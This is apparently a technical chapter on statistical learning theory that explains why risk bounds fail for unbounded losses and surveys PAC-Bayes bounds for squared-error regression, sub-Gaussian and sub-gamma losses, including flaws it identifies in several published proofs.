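- A test of whether the mean is 0 that wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time also rejects at most 5% of the time when the mean is something else.
- A confidence set that contains the true mean at least 95% of the time, for every distribution in the class, also contains any other number at least 95% of the time.
- If a procedure always gives an interval with finite ends, its probability of containing the mean comes arbitrarily close to 0 for some distributions in the class.
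- No quantity computed from the sample can serve as a dependable upper limit on the expected error of an estimate of the mean.

The theorem also covers procedures that collect data until a stopping rule is met, so an analyst cannot avoid it by sampling until the results look settled.

The coverage of the standard 95% interval, the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can fall far below 95%. If the loss is M with probability 0.0001 and 0 otherwise, then 90.5% of samples of size 1,000 are all zeros. On those samples the interval is just the point 0, which excludes the true risk, so coverage is at most 9.5%. If the probability is 0.00001, coverage is at most 1%. By the central limit theorem, the interval becomes accurate for either distribution once n is large enough, but the n required depends on the distribution, and no single n is enough for all distributions.

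The theorem holds even for the class of all distributions with finite variance, where an interval with finite ends can have coverage arbitrarily close to zero (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026, *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*). The paper proves a closely related result with two distributions that both give the value −A with probability 1 − τ. One has mean 0 and a very large variance, and the other has mean −A and variance 1. For small τ, nearly every sample of size n from either distribution consists of n copies of −A. So even when the data come from the distribution with variance 1, an interval has to allow for the one with large variance.

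The class of all bounded distributions also meets the three conditions. Each has a finite mean, any real number can be the mean of a bounded distribution, and a mixture of two bounded distributions is bounded. So knowing that a ceiling exists isn't enough if we don't know its value.

The assumptions that make a bound possible each violate one of the three requirements. A ceiling B on the loss violates the second, because the mean cannot exceed B. A known limit on the variance violates the third, because mixing two distributions with distant means can push the variance above that limit. Such assumptions limit how much rare large losses can add to the risk.

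### Lower limits without a ceiling

Losses such as squared error are never negative, so they don't meet the second condition and the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. We can therefore bound their risk from below. Suppose that all 1,000 losses equal 1. If the risk were m < 1, then by Markov's inequality each loss would reach 1 with probability at most m, so the whole sample would have probability at most m^1,000. This is below 0.05 when m is below 0.997, so with 95% confidence the risk is at least 0.997. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, prove that a likelihood-ratio test is valid for any non-negative data, and it gives the same lower bound for this sample.

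Even if the loss is non-negative, the upper limit on the risk is still infinite. As Zhu and Duchi explain, a small probability of a very large loss changes the mean a great deal but has almost no effect on a finite sample. Non-negativity excludes large negative values, but a guarantee about risk needs protection against large positive ones.

If the loss is at most B, then B minus the loss is non-negative, and a lower limit on the mean of B minus the loss gives an upper limit on the risk. For 1,000 losses of 0, the test shows that this mean is at least 0.997B, so the risk is at most 0.003B. This matches the smallest value that any valid bound can give.

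Some quantities, such as the median, can be bounded above and below without a ceiling on the loss. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* gives an interval that runs from the k-th smallest observation to the k-th largest, with k chosen from the binomial distribution. With n = 1,000 and k = 469, the median loss lies between the 469th and the 532nd smallest losses with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution. A rare large loss hardly moves the median, however large it is. The interval doesn't bound the risk, because the risk is a mean.

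### Checking the assumption against the data

A sample can't confirm an assumption about large losses, because we can mix in a huge loss that is too rare to be likely to appear in it. Take the claim that no loss exceeds 100. A single observed loss of 101 would refute it, so suppose we accept it if all 1,000 observed losses are below 100. Now let one message in 100,000 produce a loss of a billion, and let all other losses be below 100. The claim is false and the risk is above 10,000, but 99% of the time the sample contains no such loss and we accept the claim.

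We can use a sample to bound how often large losses occur, but not how large they are. If none of 1,000 losses exceeds 100, then with 95% confidence at most 0.3% of future losses will, and those few could be large enough to make the risk arbitrarily high.

The same is true of the variance, which Chen lists among the quantities that we cannot limit from above using a sample, along with the gap between the mean and the median and the largest possible value. Hammouda and colleagues can construct a lower limit on the variance that holds for every distribution with finite variance, but no such upper limit. A moderate sample variance is therefore weak evidence that the true variance is moderate. It isn't even evidence that the true variance is finite because, as *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) points out, the moments of a sample are always finite.

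A distribution with infinitely many possible values can be as close as we like to one with finitely many. *Testing the finiteness of the support of a distribution* (2012) uses this to show that no test can reliably tell the two kinds apart at a uniform error rate. The paper adds that a test is easy to design if the finite kind must lie in [0, N] for a known N.

Perhaps a finite interval requires only a milder property of the distribution, one that we could detect from a sample. Hammouda and colleagues studied a number α between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the variance comes from observations of moderate size. It is near 1 for a Gaussian distribution when n is large, and near 0 when rare extreme values produce most of the variance. If we know that α is at least a, there is an interval whose length is of order σ·√(ln(1/δ)/(na)), where σ is the true standard deviation, so the effective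 sample size is na instead of n.

They also proved that we cannot learn α from the data. An interval that is valid for every distribution with α ≥ a must have roughly this length even when the data come from a distribution with a larger α. We therefore have to choose a before seeing the sample, and the interval can be invalid if a is greater than the true α.

### Real data are always finite

One practical objection is that every real loss is bounded. Clocks, bank accounts and sensors have maximum readings, and the largest finite value in a computer's standard number format is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. On this view, the theorem applies only to distributions that never occur in practice.

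But the two-distribution argument does not use an infinite loss. Each rare-loss distribution has a largest loss, M, and a finite risk. The bound is infinite because no single M is large enough for all of them. A ceiling therefore helps only if we know its value beforehand and it is low enough. If the ceiling is the largest number the computer's format can store, the bound after 1,000 losses of 0 is at least 5 × 10³⁰⁵, which is too large to be useful.

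The reply-time problem has more realistic ceilings. Suppose the predictor was exactly right on 1,000 held-out messages and we know the largest error it could make.

| Largest possible error | Smallest root-mean-square error that a valid bound can guarantee (δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 33 seconds |
| 1 day | 79 minutes |
| 1 year | 20 days |
| Unknown | No finite value |

To guarantee an error of at most one minute, we would need at least 6 million perfect predictions if the loss ceiling is a day, and about 830 billion if it is a year.

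We also can't use the largest loss in the sample as the ceiling. If every loss in the sample is 0, that ceiling is 0, even after multiplying by a safety factor. Other samples may give a ceiling that looks more reasonable, but a loss that occurs once in 100,000 messages is still missing from about 99% of samples of 1,000 messages.

Rare, very large losses occur in ordinary applications. Hammouda and colleagues give examples including catastrophic insurance claims, occasional large gains or losses on investments, and satellite positioning errors after a lost connection. These observations are a real part of the distribution, so discarding them as outliers changes the mean we are trying to estimate. In some applications we may have good reason to think that such losses don't occur, but that is an assumption about the data distribution, and the reason for believing it has to come from outside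 the sample.

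## Squared error with unconstrained weights

Linear regression is the simplest common problem with an unbounded loss. A predictor is a vector w of d weights, its prediction for an input x is w·x, and its loss is the squared error (w·x − y)². The reply-time problem has this form, with d = 50. The classical bounds don't apply to it, but the general theorem does because it holds for any loss. We need to know whether the exponential-moment term Ψ(λ, n) is finite and how large it is. For Gaussian data, an exact formula shows that a Gaussian prior on the weights causes more trouble than unbounded data do.

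### Three ways to get a large loss

In a linear model, the outcome is y = w*·x + ε, where w* is the vector of true weights and ε is noise. The error of a predictor w is (w − w*)·x − ε. It can be large because w is far from w*, the input is large, or the noise is large.

Because the loss is never negative, the exponential moment for a fixed w is at most exp(λL(w)), as in the second section. This bound is finite whenever the risk L(w) is finite, even if the inputs and noise are unbounded. We still don't know its value, because L(w) depends on the data distribution.

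Unconstrained weights are a bigger problem, because Ψ averages over the prior and L(w) grows with the square of ‖w‖. Even with bounded data, where ‖x‖ ≤ X and |y| ≤ C, the bound on the loss of w is (X‖w‖ + C)², which depends on ‖w‖. A Gaussian prior can produce weight vectors of any length, so no single bound holds for all of them.

A problem with one weight shows that this can make Ψ infinite. Let x be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let y always be 0. The risk of w is w²/2. With probability 2⁻ⁿ every input in the sample is 0, and then L̂(w) = 0 for every w. So for each w,

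E_S[exp(λ(L(w) − L̂(w)))] ≥ 2⁻ⁿ·exp(λw²/2).

If the prior on w is Gaussian with variance σπ², the average of the right-hand side over the prior is infinite when λ ≥ 1/σπ². A larger sample shrinks the factor 2⁻ⁿ, but the average is still infinite.

### The Gaussian case in full

Shalaeva, Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression*, calculated Ψ exactly for Gaussian data. They assume that the d inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance σx², and that the noise is Gaussian with variance σε². The error of w on a random example is then Gaussian with mean 0 and variance

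v_w = σx²‖w − w*‖² + σε²,

and this variance is also the risk L(w).

If Z is a standard Gaussian variable, the average of exp(−sZ²) is 1/√(1 + 2s). The squared error on one example is v_w·Z², so we put s = λv_w/n. The n examples are independent once w is fixed, so we multiply n such factors:

E_S[exp(−λL̂(w))] = (1 + 2λv_w/n)^(−n/2).

Multiplying by exp(λL(w)) = exp(λv_w) and averaging over the prior gives

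Ψ(λ, n) = ln E_π[ exp(λv_w) / (1 + 2λv_w/n)^(n/2) ].

For any fixed w, the fraction approaches 1 as n grows. It is at most exp(λ²v_w²/n), because ln(1 + u) ≥ u − u²/2 for positive u.

The difficulty comes from weights far from w*. As ‖w‖ grows with n fixed, the numerator grows like exp(λσx²‖w‖²), while the denominator grows only like a power of ‖w‖. A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance σπ² per weight has a density that falls like exp(−‖w‖²/(2σπ²)). The average is therefore finite only if

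λ < 1/(2σx²σπ²).

At exact equality it is infinite unless w* = 0. More data raise the power in the denominator, but the exponential grows faster than any power. When w is far from w*, the risk is enormous, but there is a tiny chance that the error on the sample is much smaller because all n inputs happen to be nearly perpendicular to w − w*. Beyond the limit on λ, the exponential of the risk outweighs this tiny chance.

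The general theorem divides KL(ρ‖π) by λ. For a bounded loss, the best λ grows like √n, so this penalty shrinks as n grows. With squared error and unconstrained weights, λ can't grow with n, and the penalty stays above 2σx²σπ²·KL(ρ‖π) for every sample size.

### What the limit on λ costs

Suppose the reply-time problem has 50 inputs of variance 1, noise with a standard deviation of one minute, and a w* of length 4.4. Reply times are measured from their average, so y has mean 0. As in the spam filter example, the prior has standard deviation 1 per weight, and the posterior is centred on w* with standard deviation 0.1. The divergence is again about 100. With δ = 0.05, λ must stay below 0.5, so the bound adds more than 2 × (100 + 3) = 206 square minutes to the empirical risk.

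The true risk of this posterior is 1.5 square minutes, of which 1 comes from the noise and 0.5 from the spread of the weights. Always predicting the average reply time would give a risk of 4.4² + 1 = 20.4.

A wider posterior has a smaller divergence. But even the best posterior for λ near 0.5 brings the bound down only to 51, in the limit of unlimited data. A narrower prior allows a larger λ, but it also makes the divergence larger. Moving the posterior mean from 0 to m costs at least ‖m‖²/(2σπ²) in divergence. Dividing by a λ below 1/(2σx²σπ²) gives a penalty above σx²‖m‖², and σπ has cancelled. The risk of such a posterior is at least σx²‖m − w*‖² + σε². The sum of the two is smallest when m is halfway between 0 and w*, so with unlimited data the bound can't fall below

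σε² + σx²‖w*‖²/2,

whichever Gaussian prior centred on 0 we choose.

| Reply-time example, unlimited data | Square minutes |
|---|---|
| True risk of the posterior centred on w* | 1.5 |
| Lowest bound for any prior centred on 0 and any posterior | 10.7 |
| Risk of always predicting the average | 20.4 |
| Lowest bound for any posterior, with σπ = 1 | 51 |
| Bound for the posterior centred on w*, with σπ = 1 | 208 |

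### The sub-gamma bound of 2016

Germain and colleagues proposed the first PAC-Bayes bound designed for this problem. They assume that the loss is sub-gamma, which means that the CGF of L minus the loss is at most that of a gamma variable with variance factor s² and scale c. They average over the prior as well as over the data when they compute this CGF. With λ = n and c < 1, their bound is

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n + s²/(2(1 − c)).

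For squared error with Gaussian data and a Gaussian prior, they derive

c = 2σx²σπ² and s² = 2[σx²(σπ²d + ‖w*‖²) + σε²(1 − c)].

This is an oracle bound, since s² contains the length of the true weight vector and the variance of the noise.

The last term of the bound doesn't depend on n. The derivation of s² uses only the fact that the loss is never negative, so it drops the training loss from the exponent. As a result, s²/(2(1 − c)) is at least the average risk of a predictor drawn from the prior.

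They tested the bound on the simulated regression problem from the second section. Its 20 inputs have variance 1, w* has length 1/2, the noise has variance 1/9, and σπ² = 1/100. The loss, the negative logarithm of a Gaussian density with variance 2, equals 1.27 plus a quarter of the squared error. With these settings, s² ≈ 0.280 and c ≈ 0.005, so the permanent gap is about 0.14. For sample sizes up to a million, the sub-gamma bound was lower than the two bounds they plotted for the cropped loss, which counts every error above 3.3 as 3.3.

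A permanent gap of 0.14 is large for this problem. The best predictor has a risk of 1.29, so the bound can't fall below 1.43, while always predicting 0 has a risk of only 1.36. We can compute the risk of predicting 0 exactly from ‖w*‖ and σε², which we already need to compute s².

### An error in the proof

The proof also contains a mistake. If V_i is L(h) minus the loss of h on the i-th example, the exponential moment is the average of exp((λ/n)·(V₁ + … + V_n)) over samples and over predictors drawn from the prior. This exponential is a product of n factors, one per example. Germain and colleagues replace the average of the product with the product of the factors' averages, each taken over both the examples and the prior. This would be correct if the V_i were independent, but they all depend on the same h.

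The correct calculation averages over the examples with h fixed, which gives M_h for each of the n factors, and then averages the n-th power of M_h over the prior. The published proof averages M_h over the prior first and then takes the n-th power. By Jensen's inequality, this gives a lower bound on the exponential moment, but the proof needs an upper bound. For example, if n = 10 and M_h is 1 for half of the predictors and 3 for the others, the correct value is about 29,500 and the published formula gives 1,024.

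The step would be valid if every predictor separately satisfied the sub-gamma condition with the same s² and c. In linear regression the variance of the loss grows without bound as w moves away from w*, so no single pair of constants works for every predictor.

In the simulated problem, the loss is a quarter of the squared error plus a constant, so the limit on λ is four times 50, or 200. With λ = n = 100, the exact value of Ψ/λ is about 0.02, well below the 0.14 in the bound. If λ = n, Ψ is infinite from n = 200 onwards, so the general theorem gives no guarantee, although the published bound remains finite.

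The published inequality is in fact false for large samples, because it is supposed to hold for every posterior at once. Take n = 10,000 in the same simulated problem. In a sample of this size, there is nearly always some direction in which the average squared input is only about 0.92, although the true value is 1. Centre a posterior at distance r from 0 in that direction, with the same spread as the prior:

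1. The training sample understates the squared error by about 0.08r², and so understates the loss by about 0.02r².
2. The divergence is r²/(2 × 0.01) = 50r², which adds 0.005r² to the bound after division by n.
3. For r = 4, the true gap between risk and empirical risk is about 0.32, but the bound allows only 0.08 + 0.14 = 0.22.

No sensible learner would choose this posterior, since w* has length 1/2. But the example still invalidates the guarantee for the posteriors in the published experiment, because that guarantee relies on a statement about all posteriors. It doesn't show that the bound fails for those particular posteriors.

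Haddouche, Guedj and colleagues later restated the result as an existing theorem in *PAC-Bayes Unleashed* (2021) and compared their own bound with it, without mentioning the problem.

There is a valid version for linear regression. If we apply the same argument to the whole sample at once, with λ below 1/c, the dropped training loss gives

Ψ(λ, n)/λ ≤ σx²(σπ²d + ‖w*‖²)/(1 − λc) + σε².

Shalaeva and colleagues state the 2016 bound in this form, but their coefficient of ‖w*‖² is correct only for σπ = 1. They point out that the term doesn't shrink for any choice of λ.

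### The improved bound and its convergence

The exact formula for Ψ is always smaller than this limit, because the limit keeps the numerator exp(λv_w) and discards the denominator. Shalaeva and colleagues also give a simpler upper limit,

Ψ(λ, n) ≤ ln E_π[exp(2λ²v_w²/n)],

and make two statements about convergence. With λ fixed, they say, Ψ goes to 0 as n grows. With λ = n^(1/d)·ln(1/δ), they say that the whole bound converges to the risk.

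The first statement needs a condition on the prior, because its proof takes the limit inside the average over the prior, which isn't always allowed. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points this out and proves that the step is valid if the average of exp(λσx²‖w − w*‖²) over the prior is finite. The average is finite for every λ if the prior is on a bounded set, and for λ below 1/(2σx²σπ²) if the prior is Gaussian. The paper also includes the endpoint, but the average is infinite there. Above the endpoint, Ψ is infinite for every n, so it can't converge to 0.

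The second statement fails for every Gaussian prior because λ grows with n and eventually passes the limit, beyond which the exact Ψ is infinite. With σπ = σx = 1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.5 and λ is at least 3.0 for every n ≥ 1. The simpler upper bound contains v_w², which grows like ‖w‖⁴, so the exponential outgrows any Gaussian density. Its average under the prior is therefore infinite for every positive λ and every n.

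For a prior on a bounded set, the second statement is true when d is at least 2, but the convergence is very slow. The divergence term is KL(ρ‖π)/(n^(1/d)·ln(1/δ)), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples, or about 10¹⁵ times as many for d = 50. When d = 1, λ grows in proportion to n, and the Ψ part of the bound doesn't vanish. A λ proportional to √n avoids both problems.

Shalaeva and colleagues also extend the formula to dependent data, such as a time series in which each value depends on earlier ones. They replace v_w in the denominator with a smaller quantity based on the smallest eigenvalue of the joint covariance matrix of all the inputs. With dependent inputs, the numerator and denominator no longer balance in the limit, so a positive term remains however long the series is. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems*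 (2026) covers a wider class of dynamical models and treats bounded noise, Lipschitz losses and quadratic losses separately. Even for bounded noise, its bound contains the logarithm of a prior average of an exponential that depends on the model.

### Changing the prior

Since very long weight vectors cause the infinite average, we can remove them from the prior. Suppose that the prior produces only weights with ‖w‖ ≤ R. Then v_w is at most V = σx²(R + ‖w*‖)² + σε², and the exact formula gives Ψ(λ, n) ≤ λ²V²/n for every λ. This has the same form as the limit from Hoeffding's lemma, so λ can grow like √n. With the best λ, the bound adds

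2V·√((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n)

to the empirical risk.

In the reply-time example, take the Gaussian prior with σπ = 1 and cut it off at R = 10. A vector of 50 standard Gaussian weights is typically about 7 long, and only about one in 29,000 is longer than 10. The cut therefore hardly changes the divergence, but it greatly changes the bound. The table shows how much the bound adds to the empirical risk, in square minutes, for a divergence of 100.

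| n | Gaussian prior | Same prior, cut off at length 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | more than 206 | 42 |
| 1,000,000 | more than 206 | 4.2 |
| 100,000,000 | more than 206 | 0.42 |

The posterior must also stay inside the set, or KL(ρ‖π) is infinite, so a Gaussian posterior must be truncated to it too. The bound converges, but it is still an oracle bound because V depends on the unknown quantities ‖w*‖, σx² and σε². If ‖w*‖ is known to be at most R, R can replace it, but upper bounds on the two variances are still needed.

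Earlier in their paper, Germain and colleagues describe a stricter restriction. They give prior probability zero to any parameters whose loss could fall outside an interval [a, b], then apply a classical bound. For regression, this works only if the data are also bounded. If the noise is Gaussian, every weight vector, including w*, has an unbounded loss, so the restriction excludes every predictor.

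A prior with lighter tails than a Gaussian also works, without being truncated. Suppose its density is proportional to exp(−a‖w‖⁴) for some a > 0. This falls fast enough to offset the fourth power in v_w², so the average of exp(λ²v_w²/n) is finite as long as λ²σx⁴/n is below a. Setting λ = k√n for a small enough constant k then keeps Ψ bounded as n grows. A Laplace prior, whose density falls like exp(−‖w‖/b), has heavier tails than a Gaussian and makes Ψ infinite for every positive λ.

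The lower limit of σε² + σx²‖w*‖²/2 applies to Gaussian priors centred on 0. If we instead centre the prior on weights w₀ fitted to a separate sample, the limit contains ‖w₀ − w*‖² in place of ‖w*‖². In the reply-time example, fitting w₀ to 10,000 other messages gives an expected ‖w₀ − w*‖² of about 0.005. With σπ = 0.1, λ can go up to 50, and a posterior of the same width centred on newly fitted weights has a divergence of about 0.5. With λ = 40 and n = 10,000, the bound then adds about 0.1 square minutes, compared with more than 206 for the prior centred on 0. However, this uses half of the messages to fit the prior, and we still can't compute Ψ without knowing how far w₀ is from w*, which the theorem doesn't provide.

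### A ceiling for each predictor

Haddouche and colleagues observe that when the data are bounded, each predictor's loss has its own upper bound. Their hypothesis-dependent range (HYPE) condition requires a known function K, independent of the data, such that the loss of a predictor h never exceeds K(h) on any possible example.

With h fixed, the loss lies in [0, K(h)], so Hoeffding's lemma applies to each predictor separately. Averaging over the prior then gives

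Ψ(λ, n) ≤ ln E_π[exp(λ²K(h)²/(8n))].

(Haddouche and colleagues use 2n instead of 8n, for the same reason as Germain and colleagues.) If K is constant, this is the limit for a bounded loss from the second section. If K varies, the prior must make the average finite, so the condition on the loss becomes a condition on the prior.

Their regression example uses absolute error |w·x − y|, with ‖x‖ ≤ X and |y| ≤ C. The triangle inequality gives K(w) = X‖w‖ + C. K(w)² grows like ‖w‖², which a Gaussian prior can offset if its variance is small enough. They require σπ² < n/(λ²X²), or equivalently λ < √n/(Xσπ), so λ can grow like √n and the bound converges.

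For squared error, K(w) = (X‖w‖ + C)², and its square grows like ‖w‖⁴. The average in the same calculation is therefore infinite under any Gaussian prior, for every λ. HYPE then requires a prior on a bounded set or one with tails at least as light as exp(−a‖w‖⁴).

HYPE replaces unknown properties of the distribution with known limits on the data, so anyone who knows X and C can compute the bound from the sample. Those limits can be very loose. Haddouche and colleagues tested their bound on simulated data with 10 and with 50 inputs, where every input and every true weight lies between −10 and 10. For 10 inputs this gives C = 1,000, although the root-mean-square outcome is only about 61. With their choice of prior, one term of the bound is C²/n^(1−α), where λ = n^α. With 10,000 examples, this term is at least 100 for any α between 0 and 1, so the bound on the average absolute error exceeds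 the size of a typical outcome. They acknowledge that the bound might not be tight.

Their bound also contains a term that grows in proportion to the number of weights. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, use a similar strategy and reduce this to a square root. They assume that the loss is Lipschitz in the prediction, which means that changing the prediction by a given amount changes the loss by at most a constant multiple of that amount. They also subtract the loss of the prediction 0, which removes C from the exponent. For absolute error with ‖x‖ ≤ X, this gives

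Ψ(λ, n) ≤ ln E_π[exp(λ²X²‖w‖²/(2n))] = −(d/2)·ln(1 − λ²X²σπ²/n).

They choose λ = √n/(Xσπ√(d + 1)), which makes Ψ at most 1/2 for any number of weights. The bound then adds

(Xσπ√(d + 1)/√n)·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2/δ) + 1/2),

plus a term for the largest possible outcome that also shrinks like 1/√n.

For the reply-time weights, suppose that ‖x‖ ≤ 10, and keep σπ = 1 and a divergence of 100. The formula adds 74 minutes to the average absolute error for n = 10,000, and 0.74 minutes for n = 100 million. For n = 10,000 it uses λ = 1.4, which is a poor choice when the divergence is this large. Using λ = 7, which is still below the limit of 10, reduces the 74 minutes to about 17. Even 17 minutes is too large to be useful, since always predicting the average is off by less than 4 minutes on average. But the added amount goes to zero as n grows, which does not happen for squared error with the same Gaussian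 prior.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues mainly want a guarantee for the single predictor at the posterior mean, rather than a randomly drawn one. This requires a smooth loss, and absolute error has a corner at zero, so they use the Huber loss. For errors up to a threshold ρ₀, the Huber loss is squared error divided by a constant, (w·x − y)²/(2ρ₀). Beyond the threshold it grows linearly, which allows a Gaussian prior again. Their theorem doesn't cover squared error itself, which is not Lipschitz. Multiplying the Huber loss by 2ρ₀ to get back to square minutes also multiplies the bound by 2ρ₀, so a higher threshold makes the loss closer to squared error but the guarantee weaker.

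## Conditions on the exponential moment that replace a ceiling

If we know limits on the inputs and outcomes, we can derive a ceiling on each predictor's loss, but in many problems these limits are unknown. We can instead assume that a predictor's loss rarely falls far below its mean. The classical ceiling on the loss is the strictest assumption of this kind. Weaker assumptions give bounds of almost the same form, but with constants that are harder to know.

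### The cumulant generating function

Take a fixed predictor h and a number t ≥ 0. The cumulant generating function (CGF) of h is

Λ_h(t) = ln E[exp(t(L(h) − loss of h on one example))].

Since the examples are independent, the exponential moment for a whole sample is exp(nΛ_h(t)), with t = λ/n. The exponential-moment term of the general theorem is therefore

Ψ(λ, n) = ln E_π[exp(nΛ_h(λ/n))].

The CGF is zero at t = 0, and its slope there is zero because L(h) minus the loss has mean zero. For small t, the CGF is about t²/2 times the variance of the loss. It is convex, so the ratio Λ_h(t)/t, which will appear in the bounds, starts at zero and rises with t.

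### From a ceiling to a general tail condition

The usual conditions limit Λ_h(t) by a function ψ(t) that is the same for every predictor.

| Condition | ψ(t) | Example of a loss that meets it | What we must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | t²B²/8 | 1 for a mistake, 0 otherwise | B |
| Sub-Gaussian | t²σ²/2 | Absolute error, if the errors are Gaussian | σ² |
| Sub-gamma | t²σ²/(2(1 − ct)) for t < 1/c | Some log-density losses | σ² and c |
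| General | Any convex ψ with ψ(0) = ψ′(0) = 0, for t < b | Squared error, if the errors are Gaussian | ψ and b |

Each condition implies the ones below it in the table. A bounded loss is sub-Gaussian with σ = B/2 by Hoeffding's lemma, and a sub-Gaussian loss is sub-gamma with c = 0.

Alquier explains that a variable is sub-Gaussian for some constant if and only if its tails shrink at least as fast as a Gaussian's. If a reply-time predictor has Gaussian errors with variance v, its absolute error is sub-Gaussian with σ² = v.

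For a sub-gamma example, suppose a model gives y, the reply time as a fraction of a deadline, the density 1/(2√y), while y is actually uniform between 0 and 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the density, ln 2 + ½ ln y, which falls without limit as y approaches 0. L minus the loss is then an exponential variable with mean 1/2, shifted down by 1/2. Its CGF is −ln(1 − t/2) − t/2, which is infinite for t ≥ 2 and meets the sub-gamma condition with σ² = 1/4 and c = 1/2. Many papers instead use the term sub-exponential for losses whose tails shrink at least exponentially. With suitable constants, this is equivalent to being sub-gamma on both sides of the mean.

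The general condition allows a tighter ψ when we know more about the loss. For squared error with Gaussian errors of variance at most V, we can use ψ(t) = tV − ½ ln(1 + 2tV). At t = V = 1 this is 0.45, whereas the best sub-Gaussian bound, t²V², is 1.

*A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) describes bounding the moments of the loss as a weaker assumption than bounding its CGF. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give the example of the lognormal distribution, whose moments are all finite even though the average of exp(t × loss) is infinite for every positive t. Whether that is a problem depends on which tail of the loss the bound has to control.

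### The bound for a general ψ

If Λ_h(t) ≤ ψ(t) for every predictor h, then Ψ is at most nψ(t). For each t that we fix in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior ρ then satisfies

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(nt) + ψ(t)/t.

Banerjee and Montúfar proved this theorem in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021). With t = 1 and a sub-gamma loss, it becomes a valid version of the 2016 bound of Germain and colleagues, because the same σ² and c now hold for every predictor. With t = 1/√n, both terms shrink like 1/√n.

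If we could use the best t, a sub-Gaussian loss would add

σ·√(2(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n)

to the empirical risk, and a sub-gamma loss would add a further c·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n. With n = 10,000, a divergence of 100, δ = 0.05 and σ = 1, the first amount is 0.144. With c = 1/2, the second is only 0.005. For large samples, then, the variance factor σ² matters much more than the scale c.

### Only one tail matters

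An upper bound on the risk has to account for samples on which the empirical risk is too low. The exponent in the CGF is therefore L minus the loss, multiplied by a positive t. The CGF is large when the loss often falls well below its mean. A loss far above the mean makes the exponent negative and adds almost nothing to the average of the exponential, although it does raise L.

If the loss is never negative, then Λ_h(t) ≤ tL(h), as in the second section. Casado and colleagues use this to show that the CGF is finite for every t ≥ 0 whenever the risk is finite. This covers the lognormal loss and other heavy-tailed losses. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) adds that a known lower bound of −M is enough, because adding M to the loss makes it non-negative without changing the gap between the risks.

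For squared error with Gaussian errors of variance v, the two tails behave differently. The average of exp(t × loss) is infinite once t reaches 1/(2v), so the upper tail is only sub-gamma. But the CGF defined above is at most t²v² for every t ≥ 0, so the lower tail, which is the one that matters here, is sub-Gaussian. Rivasplata and colleagues show that the lower tail is sub-Gaussian for any non-negative loss with a finite second moment, and the bounds in the next section start from this result.

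A finite CGF can still be too large to give a useful bound. Zhang and colleagues require a constant K such that the CGF is at most t²K for every t in an interval [t₁, t₂]. They point out that if the loss is non-negative and t₁ is positive, K = L(h)/t₁ always works. With that K, the bound adds a term tK that is at least L(h), so it holds for any predictor and gives no information about its risk.

Data distributions that give the same risk can give different CGFs. A loss that always equals 1 has Λ_h(1) = 0, while the rare loss of 10,000 from the third section, which also has risk 1, has Λ_h(1) = 0.9999.

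Log-density losses can be negative and may have no lower bound. If a model predicts a Gaussian density with a fixed standard deviation s, the density has a maximum, so the loss is at least ½ ln(2πs²). If the model also predicts s and can make it arbitrarily small, the loss has no lower bound, and the CGF can be infinite for every positive t. In the example with density 1/(2√y), this happens if ln(1/y) exceeds u with probability 1/(1 + u)², which makes very fast replies more common. The risk is still finite, at about 0.19, but no choice of t gives a bound.

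A lower bound on the true risk would require control of the other tail, and Casado and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides this only for sub-exponential losses. They argue that this limitation matters less in practice because most modern models fit their training data almost perfectly, so their empirical risk rarely exceeds their true risk.

### Why we cannot choose t afterwards

The best t for a sub-Gaussian loss is √(2(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n)/σ, which depends on the trained posterior, but the theorem requires t to be fixed in advance, as with λ in the second section. For each t, the inequality may fail on up to a fraction δ of the samples, and these samples may differ from one t to another. If the bound with t = 0.1 fails on 5% of samples and the bound with t = 0.2 fails on another 5%, a learner who picks between them after training can end up with a bound that fails on 10%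 of samples. If the learner can choose among infinitely many values, the proof gives no limit on the failure probability.

This mistake appears in the two extensions of McAllester's bound mentioned in the second section, one published by Fredrik Hellström and Giuseppe Durisi in 2020 and the other by Benjamin Guedj and Louis Pujol in 2021. Both are for sub-Gaussian losses. Banerjee and Montúfar pointed out that such results don't account for how choosing t loosens the bound.

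Hellström and Durisi later repaired their result with a property special to sub-Gaussian variables. If the loss is sub-Gaussian on both sides of its mean, even the exponential of the squared gap has a finite average. The average of exp((n − 1)(L(h) − L̂(h))²/(2σ²)) over samples is at most √n. McAllester's method of comparing the risks by their squared difference then works, and t never enters the proof. The amount added to the empirical risk is

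σ·√(2(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(√n/δ))/(n − 1)).

For other losses, we need a way to pay for the choice of t.

### Grids and partitions

The simplest method uses the grid of candidate values from the second section and adds the logarithm of the number of candidates to ln(1/δ). Banerjee and Montúfar give a version for sub-Gaussian losses that covers every t up to a chosen maximum. The learner picks a ratio α > 1 between neighbouring grid values, and the bound multiplies the divergence by α and adds a term that grows only like ln(ln n).

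Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues object that a grid may miss the best value of λ. Alquier's grid runs from 1 to n, which suits a loss between 0 and 1. In the sub-Gaussian example with σ equal to one minute, the best λ is about 1,435, which lies inside the grid for n = 10,000. If we measure the same errors in hours, σ is 1/60 and the best λ is about 86,000, far outside the grid. The bound then adds 0.79 minutes instead of 0.15, only because we changed the units.

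Their alternative is to divide up the possible values of the divergence:

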